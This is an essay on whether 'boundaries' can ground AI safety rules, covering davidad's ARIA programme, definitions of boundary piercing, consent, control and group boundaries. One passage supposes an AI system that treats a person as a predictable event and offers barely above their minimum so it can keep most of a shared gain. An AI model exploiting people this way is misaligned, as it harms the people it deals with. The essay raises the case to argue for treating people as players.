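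### What became of the plan

davidad went on to direct a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained why he had stopped funding specialised AI systems for this purpose. General models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities.

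He has since become an adviser to the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. His successor, Ammann, wrote the programme's thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. It concentrates on tools that help AI agents prove software correct, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. Moral boundaries are not among the aims. To decide which risks are acceptable, the thesis proposes asking the people affected and combining their preferences, whereas boundaries were supposed to let us avoid relying on preferences.

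davidad has changed his mind too. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that until 2025 all his plans had assumed international coordination, which he no longer thinks politically feasible. He now puts more trust in the models' own judgement. Alfour and davidad, in *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, debate his claim that recent language models have grasped what it is to be good and don't merely mirror human values. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither humans nor models have discovered any such thing, and that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt.

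If davidad is right, a machine with good judgement might not need a rule about boundaries. But he and ARIA changed course because of politics and the speed of AI progress, not because they found boundary rules to be mistaken, so the rules are still worth testing.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

A rule against piercing boundaries needs a definition of piercing. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad offered one that doesn't mention agents. It starts with a simplified model of a person in which the world affects them only through the usual channels, such as their senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse relative to those of the best similar model that lets influences cross the boundary anywhere.

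One test case was to enclose someone's house in concrete while they are inside. Suppose that they used to go out nine days in ten. The simplified model still expects this, so each day they stay in has a probability of 0.1 and an error of

$$-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A model that accounts for the concrete has no error, so davidad concluded that the concrete probably pierces the boundary. He added that if the person was already effectively a prisoner, more concrete would make no difference to the error. By this definition, then, walling up a prisoner's cell does not violate the prisoner's boundary.

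Some other verdicts are just as uncomfortable. Destroying all of someone's food almost certainly doesn't pierce their boundary, since a starving person behaves much as a good model of hungry people would predict. Withholding a cure definitely doesn't pierce it either. In response, davidad proposed giving the AI system a few further goals, such as providing food and clean water. He was less sure about advertising, and called psychological harm a weak point of the whole approach.

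Other participants pointed out that one can harm people by killing their family or isolating them. Suppose everyone in the building stops speaking to the neighbour. Nobody has touched the neighbour or bypassed their senses, and infiltration may even fall because less is happening around them. In one participant's example, Steve's enemy creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without Steve ever finding out. Philosophers disagree about whether something we never learn of can harm us, but the examples of killing family and isolating someone don't depend on the answer.

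We could extend the boundary to include a person's family, friends and food, but to know how far to extend it, we would have to know what the person needs and cares about. Another participant in the discussion argued that a narrow boundary leaves many ways to destroy someone without piercing it, while a very wide one makes people cross one another's boundaries all the time. With a very wide boundary, we would need a theory of implied consent, and that theory, rather than the boundary, would determine which crossings are allowed.

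### The surgeon and the virus

The opposite problem arises when crossing a boundary wrongs no one. davidad's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A machine that simply protected skin would prevent the operation. He therefore hoped for "boundary protocols", Critch's idea about how boundaries should open as well as how to defend them, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

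To tell whether a patient's consent to surgery is valid, we have to ask whether they understood the operation and chose it, and these are questions about an agent. An agent-free theory could try to treat consent as a signal instead, so that the surgeon may cut if a "yes" crosses the patient's boundary outwards. But the same "yes" can come from a recording, from a patient who thinks the form is for an X-ray, or from one whose brother is threatening them, so the signal alone isn't enough to tell whether the consent is valid.

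A participant in the same discussion raised a puzzle about cells. Viruses often enter a cell without breaking through its membrane, because the cell lets them in as it lets in nutrients. The participant couldn't see how the two cases differ without referring to preferences. One difference is that viruses damage the cell and nutrients feed it. This distinction requires some standard of what is good or bad for the cell, but the cell doesn't have to be an agent.

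A standard based only on harm and benefit isn't enough for the patient, because it would let a surgeon operate on someone who had refused, provided the operation would help. Most people think the refusal counts even when it is unwise. Once the patient is under anaesthetic, the surgeon relies on a decision the patient made earlier. If someone arrives unconscious after an accident, there is no earlier decision to rely on, so the surgeon has to consider what would help them and what they would probably have wanted.

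### The weather and the neighbour

In the exchange about dropping the concept of agents, Lakin suggested that trying to control fate and trying to control another person violate a boundary in the same way. Someone who can't tell whether the wind or a neighbour is pushing at the door could then follow a single rule, "don't try to control what is beyond your boundary", without finding out which it was. This is often good advice, since it is futile to order the wind to drop or to try to make a neighbour want something else.

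However, wasting effort is different from wronging someone. If I can't control an event, nobody needs a rule to stop me controlling it. The attempts at control that harm other people most are usually the ones that succeed. An engineer who dams a river can let the water through or hold it back, and a kidnapper who ties someone up can let them leave or make them stay, so both have full control in Garrabrant's sense. The kidnapper has wronged the captive, but the engineer hasn't wronged the river, and if the dam floods a village, the villagers are the ones with a complaint.

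An attempt to control a person can also wrong them even if it fails. A blackmailer still wrongs a victim who refuses to pay, whereas an engineer whose dam collapses in an empty valley has wasted materials but wronged no one.

A defender could reply that both actions cross a boundary but only some crossings matter morally. That would preserve the common description, but the defender would still have to explain why the captive matters and the river doesn't. The obvious reasons are that the captive suffers, has plans that the rope prevents, and can ask to go free, which is a summons in Fichte's sense. None of these reasons is a fact about boundaries or control alone.

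Lakin's comparison is useful to the person at the door for deciding what is worth attempting, but not for deciding what they owe to whatever is on the other side, which would be nothing if it were wind.

### When someone's insides are known

In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin also suggested that other agents are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. On this view, if the observer had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign to the observer, and the idea of a boundary would no longer hold.

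The person's boundary would survive the scan on Critch's definition. During the scan, information about the brain gets out without going through the muscles, so exfiltration rises sharply. Suppose the simulation then keeps exactly in step with the brain without any further scanning. Someone who knew everything outside the person, including the simulation, would learn nothing more by looking inside, so exfiltration would be back to zero. By this measure, the scan is a single large leak in an otherwise intact boundary. The person has lost their privacy, but their skin and senses still separate them from the world.

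The scan does give its owner more power. Suppose there are ten ways of asking the neighbour to go away, and each has an independent chance of one half of working today. Without the scan, I can only pick one and hope. With it, I can try all ten on the simulation first, and the probability of finding one that works is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.999.$$

This is a reason to protect the neighbour more carefully, because a rule that stopped applying once someone could predict the neighbour completely would leave them unprotected when they were most at risk.

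In ordinary life, people also keep their claim to respect when others can predict their choices. After forty years of marriage, a woman may know what her husband will order, but he can still object if she never lets him order it. If a patient is awake, a surgeon should ask before operating, even when certain that the patient would agree. Predicted consent matters mainly when asking is impossible, as it is after the accident. Lakin's suggestion would also make the patient sovereign for a surgeon without a scan but not for a colleague who had one, although the patient and the patient's wishes are the same. The suggestion is more plausible as a claim about when an observer finds the idea of a boundary useful.

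davidad suggested an alternative in the same dialogue, though he said he hadn't thought much about it. An AI system might understand people so well that it would naturally see them as "NPCs", the characters in a video game that the program controls. He proposed using boundaries to pick out the humans, and then defining a cooperative game in which they count as players anyway.

A small example illustrates the difference. Suppose that a system and a person can produce 10 units of something together, but only 4 and 1 if they work alone. If the system treats the person as an event to predict, and predicts that they will accept anything above 1, it can offer slightly more than 1 and keep almost 9. If both are players, they might use John Nash's bargaining solution, which in this simple case splits the gain from cooperation equally. The gain is 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so the person gets

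$$1 + \tfrac{5}{2} = 3.5$$

and the system gets 6.5. The system's prediction is equally accurate in both cases, and only the person's standing has changed.

Designers could adopt this rule without proving that people are agents, so the doubts behind the agent-free argument don't undermine it. But stating the rule requires the concept of an agent, because a cooperative game needs players who have options and prefer some outcomes to others.

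### Families, countries and tumours

People also belong to groups that have boundaries of their own. One participant in the discussion of Lakin's post argued that a friendship, a family, a company and a city each have a membrane that may need protection. There are a great many such groups. Twenty people could form

$$2^{20} - 21 = 1{,}048{,}555$$

different groups of two or more, and what protects one group may harm another. When police break into a house to stop a man beating his wife, they cross the household's boundary to protect hers. A government that invokes its borders to keep out criticism may be protecting the country's boundary at its citizens' expense.

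The participant proposed adding up all the boundaries with different weights, so that individual humans would get most of the total. Lakin asked why designers shouldn't write that in directly. The participant answered that a fixed list might leave out dogs, or people outside the state that drew it up.

The weights can't come from the boundaries themselves. Each cell in a tumour has a membrane, yet nobody objects when a surgeon destroys millions of them to save a patient. Some groups end without any loss that a rule should prevent, as when two friends agree to part. And a company whose employees all work from home may have no clear membrane except their bodies, although it is as much an agent as a company with an office. In each case, we decide how much a boundary matters by asking who would suffer, or whose choices we would override, if it broke.

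### Deciding without knowing

Some judgements require only the concepts of boundaries and control. Someone can find that a wall leaks, that an action has made a model's predictions worse, or that trying to stop the wind is futile, without taking a view on whether there is an agent on the other side of the boundary.

Something can be harmed only if things can go well or badly for it, but it doesn't have to be an agent. A patient under anaesthetic can be harmed while controlling nothing. Opening a window interferes with a thermostat's control of the temperature, but most people wouldn't say this harms the thermostat.

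Judgements about consent, autonomy and cooperation do need an agent, usually one that can understand a request and answer it. The thermostat can't agree to the open window or refuse it. The answers can also differ from one judgement to another. In the 2026 interview, davidad used the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of seven ways to treat someone as an object. They include using someone as a tool, denying that they have experiences and denying that they can judge for themselves. He argued that people wrongly expect one answer to cover the whole list. In his view, it is fine to use an AI system as a tool but harmful to train it to deny any inner life. Many people would reject his belief that AI systems have an inner life, but they can accept that each item on the list needs its own argument.

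Needing these concepts doesn't mean having to be certain that they apply. Suppose someone is about to brick up a cellar and hears a scratching noise below. It may be a loose pipe, or a child who has fallen and can't call out. If looking costs 1 unit of trouble and walling in a child would be 10,000 times as bad, they should look whenever the probability of a child is above

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

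They can do this calculation without knowing what is in the cellar, but they need the idea of a being that could be harmed there. A theory with only membranes and uncontrollable events would give them no reason to treat the child differently from the pipe. If they call down the stairs and somebody answers, they will have to consider that person's wishes as well as the person's safety.
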